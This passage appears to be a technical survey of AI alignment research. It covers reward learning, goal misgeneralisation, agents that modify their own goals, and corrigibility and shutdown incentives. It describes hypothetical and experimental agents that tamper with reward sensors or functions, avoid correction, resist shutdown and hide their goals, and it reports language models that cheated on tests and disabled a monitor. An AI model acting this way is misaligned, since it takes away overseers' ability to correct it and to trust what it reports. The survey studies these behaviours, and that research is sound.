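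This is a good answer about the prior, but a bad rule for evidence can still mislead an agent whose prior includes the right goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes, A or B, from blocks. The person wants A, but the robot starts out 70% sure of B. At one point, someone building A alone would have to put the next block at the side, while someone building B alone could put it at the side or on top. The person puts it at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone, so it raises the probability of A from 0.3 to

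0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46.

The robot still rates B as more likely, so it places the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have become certain of B. Nothing the person can do at this point will get them shape A, and the same is true whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by changing only the rule for evidence. Their robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it, so it treats a block at the side as a clear sign of A. They prove that, in a class of assistance games that includes this one, such a robot identifies the goal in a single step, whatever its prior. Other researchers have worried that this rule will fail if people do not choose their moves to inform the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the rule makes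 the robot more responsive to what people do, even when its assumption about them is inaccurate.

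## The view that training gives a network goals nobody wrote

The value learner, Hibbard's agent and the reward maximiser all follow decision rules that their designers wrote. Most reinforcement learning today instead trains a neural network, and nobody writes down what the network should aim at. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against assuming that such a network aims at reward in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. If he is right, Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box does not automatically apply to trained networks, because it starts from an agent that chooses actions by expected reward.

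### What reward does during training

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO and an older, simpler algorithm called REINFORCE. The network takes in the situation, s, and gives each possible action, a, a probability π(a|s). The agent picks its action at random with these probabilities. When it receives a reward R, REINFORCE changes the network's weights, θ, by

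Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a|s).

The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the log-probability of the action the agent took. The learning rate, α, is a fixed number that scales each step. Because R multiplies the gradient, a positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, a negative reward makes it less likely, and zero reward changes nothing. Practical versions usually first subtract the expected reward, so that an action becomes more likely only when the result is better than expected.

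The reward R appears in the training update but not in the policy π(a|s), so the network can act without predicting reward. As long as reward is not one of its inputs, the network would act the same way if engineers switched the reward off after training.

The chess example shows how this differs from maximising reward. Suppose the agent starts each game by choosing between honest play, which brings an average reward of 0.2, and rigging the sensor, which brings 1. A reward maximiser that knows these values rigs the sensor in the first game. A policy-gradient network that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of rigging has about a 90% chance of playing 100,000 games without trying it, and a reward it never receives does not affect its weights. If a single weight w sets the odds of rigging at e^w and the learning rate is 1, rigging the sensor once raises w by almost exactly 1, which increases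 the chance of rigging to only about 2.7 in a million.

Much longer training would change this. If p is the chance of rigging, the average update to w is p × (1 − p) × (1 − 0.2) per game. At that rate, p reaches one half after about 1.25 million games. Convergence theorems in reinforcement learning describe the limit of such training, where a learner that tries everything often enough ends up with the policy that gets the most reward. Turner replies that real agents do not explore like this. A very rewarding drug on the other side of the world does not make anyone travel there to take it, and an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

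### The pizza test

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and receive no reward. The definition concerns the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

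Turner expects most trained agents to choose the pizza, and he explains why by describing how a person comes to want it. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste releases reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would strengthen that thought too, and the person would come to care more about reward itself, but reward does not automatically produce such thoughts.

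He applies this to a robot whose trainers press a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The training strengthens its responses to trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because its past decisions depended on trash and not on the button. It may have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press it again and collect less trash.

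Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected for having many descendants, yet people mostly want other things. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, which is the only red thing around. Training then selects as strongly for seeking red things as for seeking reward.

This answer refutes the claim that training must produce reward optimisers, but reward is still one of many goals that training could produce. Turner expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, and in 2025 he conceded that a language model could learn to think about reward in its earlier training, and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen those thoughts.

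### Agents that search for reward

Turner's essay covers only model-free methods, in which the designers do not build in a world model for planning. He accepts that an agent such as AIXI, which searches explicitly for the plan with the highest predicted reward, does maximise reward.

Many real systems combine search with learned judgement. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to rate the positions it reaches. Turner does not count it as optimising reward, since much of its skill comes from the network's ratings. He thinks the classification depends mainly on how much a system relies on search when it chooses an action. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, is harder to classify because it also played simulated games to the end and averaged their actual results.

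### Networks that learn to plan

Critics reply that the training method does not determine what the trained network does. A model-free algorithm can adjust a network until the network itself contains a planner, and that planner might aim at reward.

A slot machine with two arms shows how this could happen. The left arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.2, and occasionally they swap. A simple network that takes no input learns to pull the left arm, and keeps pulling it after a swap until further training changes its weights. A network with a memory can receive its past rewards as input, and training favours one that uses them to detect swaps. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the arms have just swapped. Each failure to pay is four times as likely if they have, so the odds of a swap rise from 1:99 to 64:99 after three failures in a row and 256:99 after four. Ignoring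 any further swaps, the best policy is to change arms after the fourth failure. A trained network can approximate this policy with its weights frozen.

Such a network clearly responds to reward. But the slot machine has no task apart from getting reward, so it cannot show whether the network would choose the task or the reward in the pizza test.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a learned planner inside a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's designers gave it no explicit world model. The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether the agent would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. Together,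 the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes from both ends and replaced some that were blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's plan by changing the network's activity to represent the long route. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90–99% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in at most 34% and 32% of trials, respectively.

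This is good evidence that model-free training can produce a planner, which supports half of the critics' reply. It does not show that the planner's goal is reward, because the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded are about boxes and targets. In ordinary Sokoban, a network whose goal is to put boxes on targets would make the same plans as one whose goal is reward.

### A goal function under constant revision

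In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the human brain, describes an agent that has a planner by design. The agent learns a world model and a value model, which predicts how much reward different outcomes will bring. It cannot query the real reward function about imaginary outcomes, so it has to judge its plans by the value model. At any given moment, the value model therefore works like a goal function.

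A separate routine keeps editing the value model to match the rewards that arrive. Byrnes pictures it as a little demon that changes the agent's desires without understanding them. Suppose the agent values an outcome at 10 but receives a reward of −5, an error of −15. If the routine corrects a fifth of each error, it lowers the value by 3, to 7. It also has to estimate which part of the agent's world model the error came from, and it may simply pick whatever the agent was thinking about. The planner and the routine together form a system that maximises reward, but the planner alone pursues whatever the routine has trained it to value.

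The planner could learn to value reward itself, since a capable agent's world model may include its own reward signal. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks nearly all humans have at most the weak drive, partly because the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit for it.

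Suppose eating candy brings a reward of 1, and a child predicts reward by adding up the values of the concepts they have in mind. A child who knows only about candy learns to value it at 1. Years later, the child learns that candy also sets off a reward signal in the brain. The prediction is already correct, so the signal's value stays at 0. A second child, who knows about both from the start and whose learning splits the credit equally, values each at 0.5. In the pizza test, the first child prefers candy without the signal, by 1 to 0, and the second is indifferent.

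If the routine mostly credits what the agent had in mind just before the reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much credit. But the routine may also favour concepts that are simple functions of the agent's sensory inputs, which could give the signal more credit.

Cohen's agent tests its reward by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Byrnes's agent would not do this, because it has learned to value the number on the magic box and expects no benefit from the paper. But if it tried the paper anyway, it would receive a reward of 1 instead of the 0.4 it had predicted, and the routine might credit the paper with the difference. So its goal is safe from this kind of revision only while it has no other reason to try the paper.

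Byrnes complains that even experts sometimes write as if reinforcement learners always plan to maximise future reward, and cites Armstrong and colleagues' paper on the banker and the doctor as an example. A commenter replies that such work usually assumes a reward-maximising planner, and so applies to agents that someone designs that way.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration that training with a correct reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal. The researchers used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the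 level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal, and so scores badly on a correct reward function. This differs from misspecification, in which the agent scores well on a badly written reward function.

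Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different goals. PPO trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that predicts future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions at the wall where the coin used to be, and the coin made no discernible difference to those values. The actor had learned to move right, and when the researchers made the wall permeable, it ran straight through in all 114 cases. A planner that used the critic as its goal function would have stopped at the wall.

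These claims are about behaviour. Langosco and colleagues do not show that the network represents a goal or searches for ways to reach it, and moving right may be just a habit.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

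Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that training can produce a policy that pursues a substitute for the intended goal whenever levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. Let m be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. A policy that pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most m. If m ≤ ε, training can end with that policy. For example, if m = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the policy's average training loss is at most 0.01, which is within the limit. If every level after training separates the two goals and the policy loses 0.9 on each, its average loss rises to 0.9.

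The theorem shows only that training can produce the wrong goal, but experiments show that it does. In one game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, the agent learned the right goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one.

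Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods for finding the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. With these methods, the mouse learned to find the cheese when only 1% of the original levels had it away from the corner. The methods sometimes fail, especially when the best possible score is hard to estimate. They also need a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, which designers may not have thought about.

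### Predicting and checking a learned goal

The designers of a trained network choose its reward function and training situations, but they do not directly choose between a reward signal and a goal function. The resulting network may pursue reward, the intended task or something else. Suppose three chess networks are trained in a setting where none of them can reach the reward sensor. One values winning, another values reward, and the third wants something in the distant future and wins so that its developers will keep using it. They could all play identically. If they later gain access to the sensor, the first leaves it alone and the second rigs it. The third does whatever best serves its long-term aim, which may mean leaving the sensor alone while people are watching.

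*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a general account in which training strengthens whatever motives lead to rewarded behaviour. Several very different motives can lead to the highest reward, and so can a mixture of narrow habits. Predicting which will result requires considering what the network was like before reinforcement learning and which motives it can learn most easily. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural candidate because it is a simple goal and needs no extra reasoning about why reward would be useful.

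The variety of training matters here too, but it can have the opposite effect from the one in CoinRun. *Physics of RL toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* models a network that reasons about reward in a fraction p of its attempts. Its expected reward is

p × k + (1 − p) × l,

where k is its average reward when it reasons about reward and l is its average when it does not. If k is 0.8, l is 0.5 and p is 0.01, the expected reward is 0.503, so reward-seeking barely affects the total at first. But if that reasoning helps in every environment while other skills help only in their own, each new environment strengthens it further. In the model, a network that rarely thinks about reward at the start needs a greater variety of environments before reward-seeking takes over. This is a hypothesis built on strong simplifications, and its author proposes experiments to test it.

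Adding levels where the coin has been moved teaches an agent to pursue the coin rather than the wall. Adding many unrelated tasks might teach it to pursue reward, which all the tasks have in common. Designers therefore need to consider which goals a new training situation would rule out, as well as how many situations there are.

Someone still has to write the reward function. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes imagines programmers whose source code has a slot for it, and says nobody knows what to put there so that the resulting AI cares whether people live or die. Unlike Hibbard's designers, who have to describe good states of the world correctly, these programmers have to predict what a learning system will come to value. Even a perfect description of good states could fail as a training signal, as the reward for the coin did.

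Designers can check which goal a network has learned by testing it in situations where the likely goals lead to different actions, but they have to think of those situations first. They can also look inside the network, though in CoinRun, inspecting only the critic would have given the wrong answer about where the actor was going. Bush and colleagues had more success with a network that played a game about pushing boxes onto targets, but they had to guess in advance which concepts it would plan with, which was fairly easy for that game.

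## Whether an agent will keep its goal function and accept correction of it

An agent that can rewrite its own program could get a high score without tricking a camera. It could replace its goal function with one that gives every state the highest score, and then stop working. If capable agents would do this, giving them goal functions would achieve very little.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all such agents would refuse changes to their goal functions. He reasoned in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) that an agent chooses changes to itself as it chooses any other action, by predicting the results and scoring them with its current goal function. Suppose an arsonist offers to give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent predicts that it would then burn books, which scores very badly by its current goal, so it declines. In *rational agents have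 universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists even a modest change that would make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, in which an agent would change its goal function. An agent whose function rewards it for storing a goal function that always equals zero does best by storing one. An agent with a very large function might save memory by deleting parts it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would leave it worse off, and show this desire to its rivals to deter them.

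### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the informal argument into theorems. In the first version of their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the goal function it will have at the next step, which can be its present one. A second version lets the agent choose its next policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Both versions deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by allowing almost any change at any time.

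The agent values an action by adding up the scores it expects at all future steps. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The designers must also decide which goal function supplies those scores and which policy the agent assumes will choose its later actions.

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The agent can replace its goal function with one that always returns 1 by typing a certain command instead of a move. To see what each kind of agent would do, suppose a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the agent wins 60% of its games, and γ is 0.9. The weights of all future games add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that the agent plays one more game normally after giving the command. After that game, every move is equally good by its new function, and it wins only one game in ten.

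| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy assumed to act | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Present or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal function, since always choosing the function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for it (Theorem 14). Scores cannot exceed 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this one is worth exactly that. According to Everitt and colleagues, designers create this incentive when they build an agent to maximise its score at each step, as in reinforcement learning. In the worst case, the agent would afterwards care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores. Or it might not care whether anyone switched it off.

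The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. Theorem 15 states that two policies have the same value to the agent if they differ only in one change they make to it. The agent predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever it does to itself, so it doesn't account for the effect of the change. It might therefore damage its own circuits by accident. In the chess example, it would expect a total of 6 after the change but get 1.5.

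The realistic agent keeps its goal function because it foresees that its future self would play badly if the function changed, and it scores those future games by its present function. By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then whatever it observes, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original function. A policy that would act worse than the original after some possible observation has a lower expected value, because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero. An optimal agent therefore does not choose that policy, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. The theorem covers only situations that the agent actually reaches.

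Hibbard had already proved that an agent would not change its goal function, but he assumed that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, since it would otherwise have no reason to go to the trouble. The 2016 paper replies that this shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged, which is true even of ignorant agents. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent chooses between equally good options. The theorem also allows harmless changes, such as faster code, so designers do not need to penalise self-modification.

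The theorems also correct Omohundro's argument by showing that intelligence alone does not make an agent keep its goal. The agent must foresee how changes to itself will affect its behaviour and judge the results by its present goal function. A very intelligent hedonistic agent would still type the command. Even a realistic agent may tamper with its inputs, such as by reprogramming the chessboard to report wins.

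### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that the guarantee fails for an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount, ε. After t steps, the worst possible loss from then on is

ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

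The loss grows exponentially because the agent gives little weight to the distant future. With γ at 0.9, losing everything from 66 steps ahead onwards lowers the agent's present valuation by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could therefore accept a change to itself that makes it useless after 66 steps.

Errors of knowledge do not grow in this way, because the agent has no reason to make a slightly wrong goal function worse. If it always chooses the best action according to a goal function that is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, its loss never exceeds 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs.

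Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate that badly. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent, so their result is a reason to want agents that accept correction, since a good goal may not stay good without it.

### Rocks, diamonds and a mistaken reward function

An agent that uses current-goal evaluation judges all future outcomes, including changes to itself, by the goal function it has when it makes its plan. A standard reward maximiser instead scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force at that time. Everitt and colleagues develop current-goal evaluation in their 2021 paper on reward tampering and suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, for his Gödel machine. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues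 call it an elegant solution for agents that simulate the results of their plans, and note that it is easiest to build when the agent knows the reward function.

The 2021 paper illustrates it with a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent can change the reward function. At each step, the reward is

w_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_r × (rocks in the goal area).

Each weight is either 1 or −1. The designers want w_d to be 1 and w_r to be −1, but have set them the wrong way round, so the agent initially gets reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. Two squares of the grid reverse the weights when the agent steps on them. The user stands on another square and sets both weights correctly when the agent passes.

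The standard reward maximiser sets both weights to 1 and collects everything. When the goal area holds one diamond and one rock, the maximiser receives a reward of 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, whereas the intended function gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0.

**The agent that plans for changes to its goal** is the realistic agent of the 2016 paper. It scores the future with the mistaken function and predicts that meeting the user would make it start collecting diamonds and removing rocks. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the weights unchanged and collects rocks. Each rock in the goal area is worth 1 under its own function and −1 under the intended one, so by the designers' standard it does worse than the agent that tampered.

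**The agent that ignores changes to its goal** also scores the future with its present function, but plans as if it will use that function to choose all its later actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, who stands on its most direct route to the rocks. The user corrects the weights as the agent passes, and the agent then plans with the corrected function and collects diamonds. A single diamond then scores 1 by the intended function.

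The agent that ignores changes uses the same rule as the ignorant agent. The 2016 paper treats that agent's indifference as a danger, but in the grid it lets the user correct the mistake. It is still dangerous because the agent would also step on a square that reverses a weight if that square lay on its route. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let people change it. An agent that ignores changes may also waste effort, for instance by moving rocks into the goal area and later having to remove them.

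When designers choose a learning algorithm, they may unknowingly choose whether the agent has a reason to avoid correction. Suppose the best action in some situation is worth 10, but half the time a correction makes the agent take an action worth 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, bases the situation's value on the best available action, so the value stays at 10 despite the corrections. SARSA, another standard algorithm, uses the actions the agent actually takes, so it assigns the situation a value of 5, which gives the agent a reason to avoid it. The 2021 paper cites analyses suggesting that this difference may hold for some versions of the two algorithms.

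### Three assumptions about the function

The 2021 paper's conclusions depend on the three assumptions below. All three must hold to guarantee that an agent that plans for changes to its goal function has no reason to influence the function except to preserve it. If an agent ignores such changes, the first and third are enough to guarantee that it has no reason to influence the function at all.

- **The function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it, since the agent might then change its function to convince them that it will cooperate. Omohundro's agent that displays a desire for revenge is a hostile version of the same case.
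- **The function is uninformative.** It carries no information about how the world will develop. This fails if, for example, the user's reaction to a change in the function would tell the agent something useful. The agent might then change its function to see what the user does.
- **The function is state-based.** It scores states of the world, and not which function the agent will have. Omohundro's agent that wants to store a function with the value zero violates this assumption, and so replaces its function.

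These assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly for an agent that works among people. Its operators will probably inspect its goal, and they will treat the agent differently depending on what they find.

### The cost of protecting a wrong goal

The rock-collecting agent shows why goal preservation worries people who expect designers to make mistakes. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with a goal function U that learns its programmers meant to give it another, U*. The agent still scores the change by U, so it has a reason to prevent the correction, and perhaps to hide that its goal is U. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report the breakage, and preserves the programmers' control over any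 new agents it creates.

Some philosophers doubt that rational agents must protect their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal is not in itself irrational, because rationality requires an agent to take the means only to the goals it has, and it no longer has the abandoned one. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that every rational agent will preserve its goals, but it does not affect Theorem 16, which concerns an agent that compares its options before the change, when it still has the original function.

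The argument that an agent will resist shutdown is separate from the argument that it will keep its goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an analysis by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that finds a bias towards preserving one's desires but none towards preserving oneself. The paper argues that an agent doesn't need a general bias to resist shutdown when its goal takes time to achieve, because an early shutdown would interfere with the goal.

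*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an action can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. An agent that wants to win at chess and also to obey its operators might do better overall by stopping when told to. According to the paper, both the argument that agents will resist shutdown and the experiments on existing systems need much more support to establish that shutting down AI will be catastrophically difficult. Whether agents will resist in practice therefore remains open, but this gives designers no reason to build a realistic agent with a goal they might want to change.

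### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues object to adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because the agent would then search for forms of interference that the penalties do not cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would prefer an agent that never has an incentive to interfere.

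They examine a simple case in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. The agent's goal function scores its work if the button is not pressed, and gives a fixed score, c, for shutting down if it is. They prove that the agent can be led to prevent the button press if c is too low, and to cause it if c is too high.

Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. By spending 1 point of effort, the agent can reduce this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

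| Score for shutting down | Work normally | Prevent the button press | Cause the button press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With c at 10, the agent has nothing to gain from interfering. In this example, any value between 7.75 and 10.25 would work, but a smaller penalty for interfering would narrow the range towards 10. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had introduced the general idea with an AI whose overseer can destroy it with a detonator. A sufficiently capable AI would try to seize the detonator unless it was indifferent to whether the detonator went off.

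Indifference leaves the agent with no reason to fight over the button or to maintain it. If the wire to the button breaks, the agent in the example still expects 10 points, so it would not spend even a little effort on repairs. It therefore fails the requirement that a corrigible agent repair its safety measures or report the fault.

### Deferring to people under uncertainty

Another approach makes the agent uncertain about its goal, so that an attempt to switch it off is evidence that its plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to model this idea. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Going ahead is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the owner knows the plan's value and would switch the robot off if the plan were bad, letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 =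 0.6.

The robot defers only while it trusts the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e. The robot does better by disabling the switch once e exceeds 0.4. *The Oversight Game* cites a later result that even an agent with the right goal may resist shutdown if it has information that the person lacks.

Soares and colleagues object that this approach fails when the mistake is in how the agent learns its goal. Their example is an agent that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being switched off when people object to the drugs. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions can likewise lead an agent to ignore a correction.

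Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two designs. The agent learns its goal in a way it cannot influence, and it ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process. If the process goes wrong, people can replace it with one that returns whatever reward function they have installed, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a method for changing almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates to it. The method first gives the agent an effortless way to refuse any update, so that the agent has no reason to block updates by other means. It then predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent receives this predicted value as its reward whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent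 considers only this immediate reward.

Hudson's example is a grid in which the agent has to cross a square that may send a shutdown request on the way to its target. It can first make a detour to a button that prevents such requests. Suppose reaching the target directly is worth 10, the detour costs 1, and the square sends a request half the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
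|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and stops if asked. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it would have without the transformation.

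The proof needs conditions much like those of the 2021 paper. The original goal must not include its own survival, and an action must have the same results whichever goal the agent has. Blocking updates must also have at least a small downside for the agent, because the method does not discourage interference that has none. An extension covers new agents the agent creates, but it needs a list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

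*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent maximises the sum of a single reward over time, no choice of reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button in every environment where the agent can switch itself off or rewire its reward. The paper instead gives the agent several rewards in strict order of priority, so the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out forbidden actions. Hudson's method is probably compatible with this result, since the benefit of rewiring comes through later rewards, which Hudson's agent ignores.

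Hudson also tested the method on language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected cheating. When the instructions gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models disabled it in 73% of cases. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%. The models still cheated in about 92% of cases, and the monitor caught almost all of them. The method should produce this result, because it stops the agent from resisting correction but does not improve its original goal. However, the models were following a goal described in their instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence of what they would do if they had to acquire the goal through training.

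### Testing correction in trained networks

These designs assume that the agent follows the decision rule its designers wrote, but a trained network might learn something else. For large problems, Hudson proposes training a critic to predict the values that the transformed goal needs, and considers it reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the beliefs of the part that acts. This assumption may be unreliable, because the critics and actors in the CoinRun agents had learned different goals.

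A useful experiment would train some networks on the transformed reward and others on the original, with a deliberate mistake in the goal. The researchers would then try to correct the mistake while giving the networks new ways to prevent the correction, none of which had appeared in training. A network that had only learned to leave one familiar button alone might use these new methods. Some of the methods should appear likely to succeed, because a network with a long-term aim of its own might accept correction only while resistance seemed certain to fail.

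Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if guaranteeing that it will survive all approved updates never changes which actions are best. Researchers could test for this by comparing what a network does when it expects that a correction may take effect with what it does when it expects that none can. If it behaves well only when it expects that a correction may take effect, it is probably trying to avoid correction.

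## Whether a goal can be stated in terms of a world model the agent has yet to learn

In Hibbard's setup, the designers have to write the goal function before the agent has learned its world model, so they do not know which variables a state will contain or how the agent will store them.

The difficulty depends on what the designers know about the agent's environment, and Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If they know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program the model themselves and write the goal function in its terms. If they know nothing about it, they cannot write a goal function over a model. The physical world lies between the two. It is too complex for anyone to program a model of it in advance, but designers know that it contains people, businesses and crops.

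Hibbard doubts that other kinds of goal do better when designers know nothing about the environment. A reward that accurately guides the agent already contains a lot of knowledge about the environment. Someone who knows nothing about the world also cannot say which observations would be good.

For agents in the physical world, Hibbard relies on specifications, which are descriptions that an algorithm later matches to the learned model. They can include text, images, recordings, tables of numbers or anything else that helps. One of his examples is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designers might supply John Smith's name, address and photograph. The algorithm would have to find the part of the model that represents him, and then the part that represents his health.

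### When the description does not fit

The search may find nothing. Hibbard says that the agent then fails, or keeps learning in the hope that a matching structure will appear.

The algorithm may also find more than one match. In Hibbard's small world of hidden variables, the specification was "the variable that neither sensor shows", which works only because there is exactly one. Suppose a father and son called John Smith live at the same address, and the algorithm gives each a 50% chance of being the right one. An agent that averages over these two possibilities assigns a value of 0.5 to curing either man, so it has no reason to prefer the one its designers meant. *Ontology identification*, an essay on this problem, recommends that the agent ask its programmers in such cases.

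Hibbard expects agents to keep learning, and accepts that the match between a specification and the model may change as they do. An early model might have a single variable for whether John Smith is up and about, which a later model might replace with separate variables for how he feels and how well his organs work. The agent's goal would then depend on which of these the algorithm chose, even though nobody had edited the goal function.

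Hibbard assumes that the algorithm exists but does not supply it, pointing instead to research on recognising people and objects. Software now recognises faces very well, but a goal function must also find the part of the model that stands for John Smith when no camera can see him.

### An agent told to make diamond

The best-known example of a shifting match is in *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition, as carbon atoms each covalently bound to four others. The agent has unlimited computing power, which removes many other difficulties.

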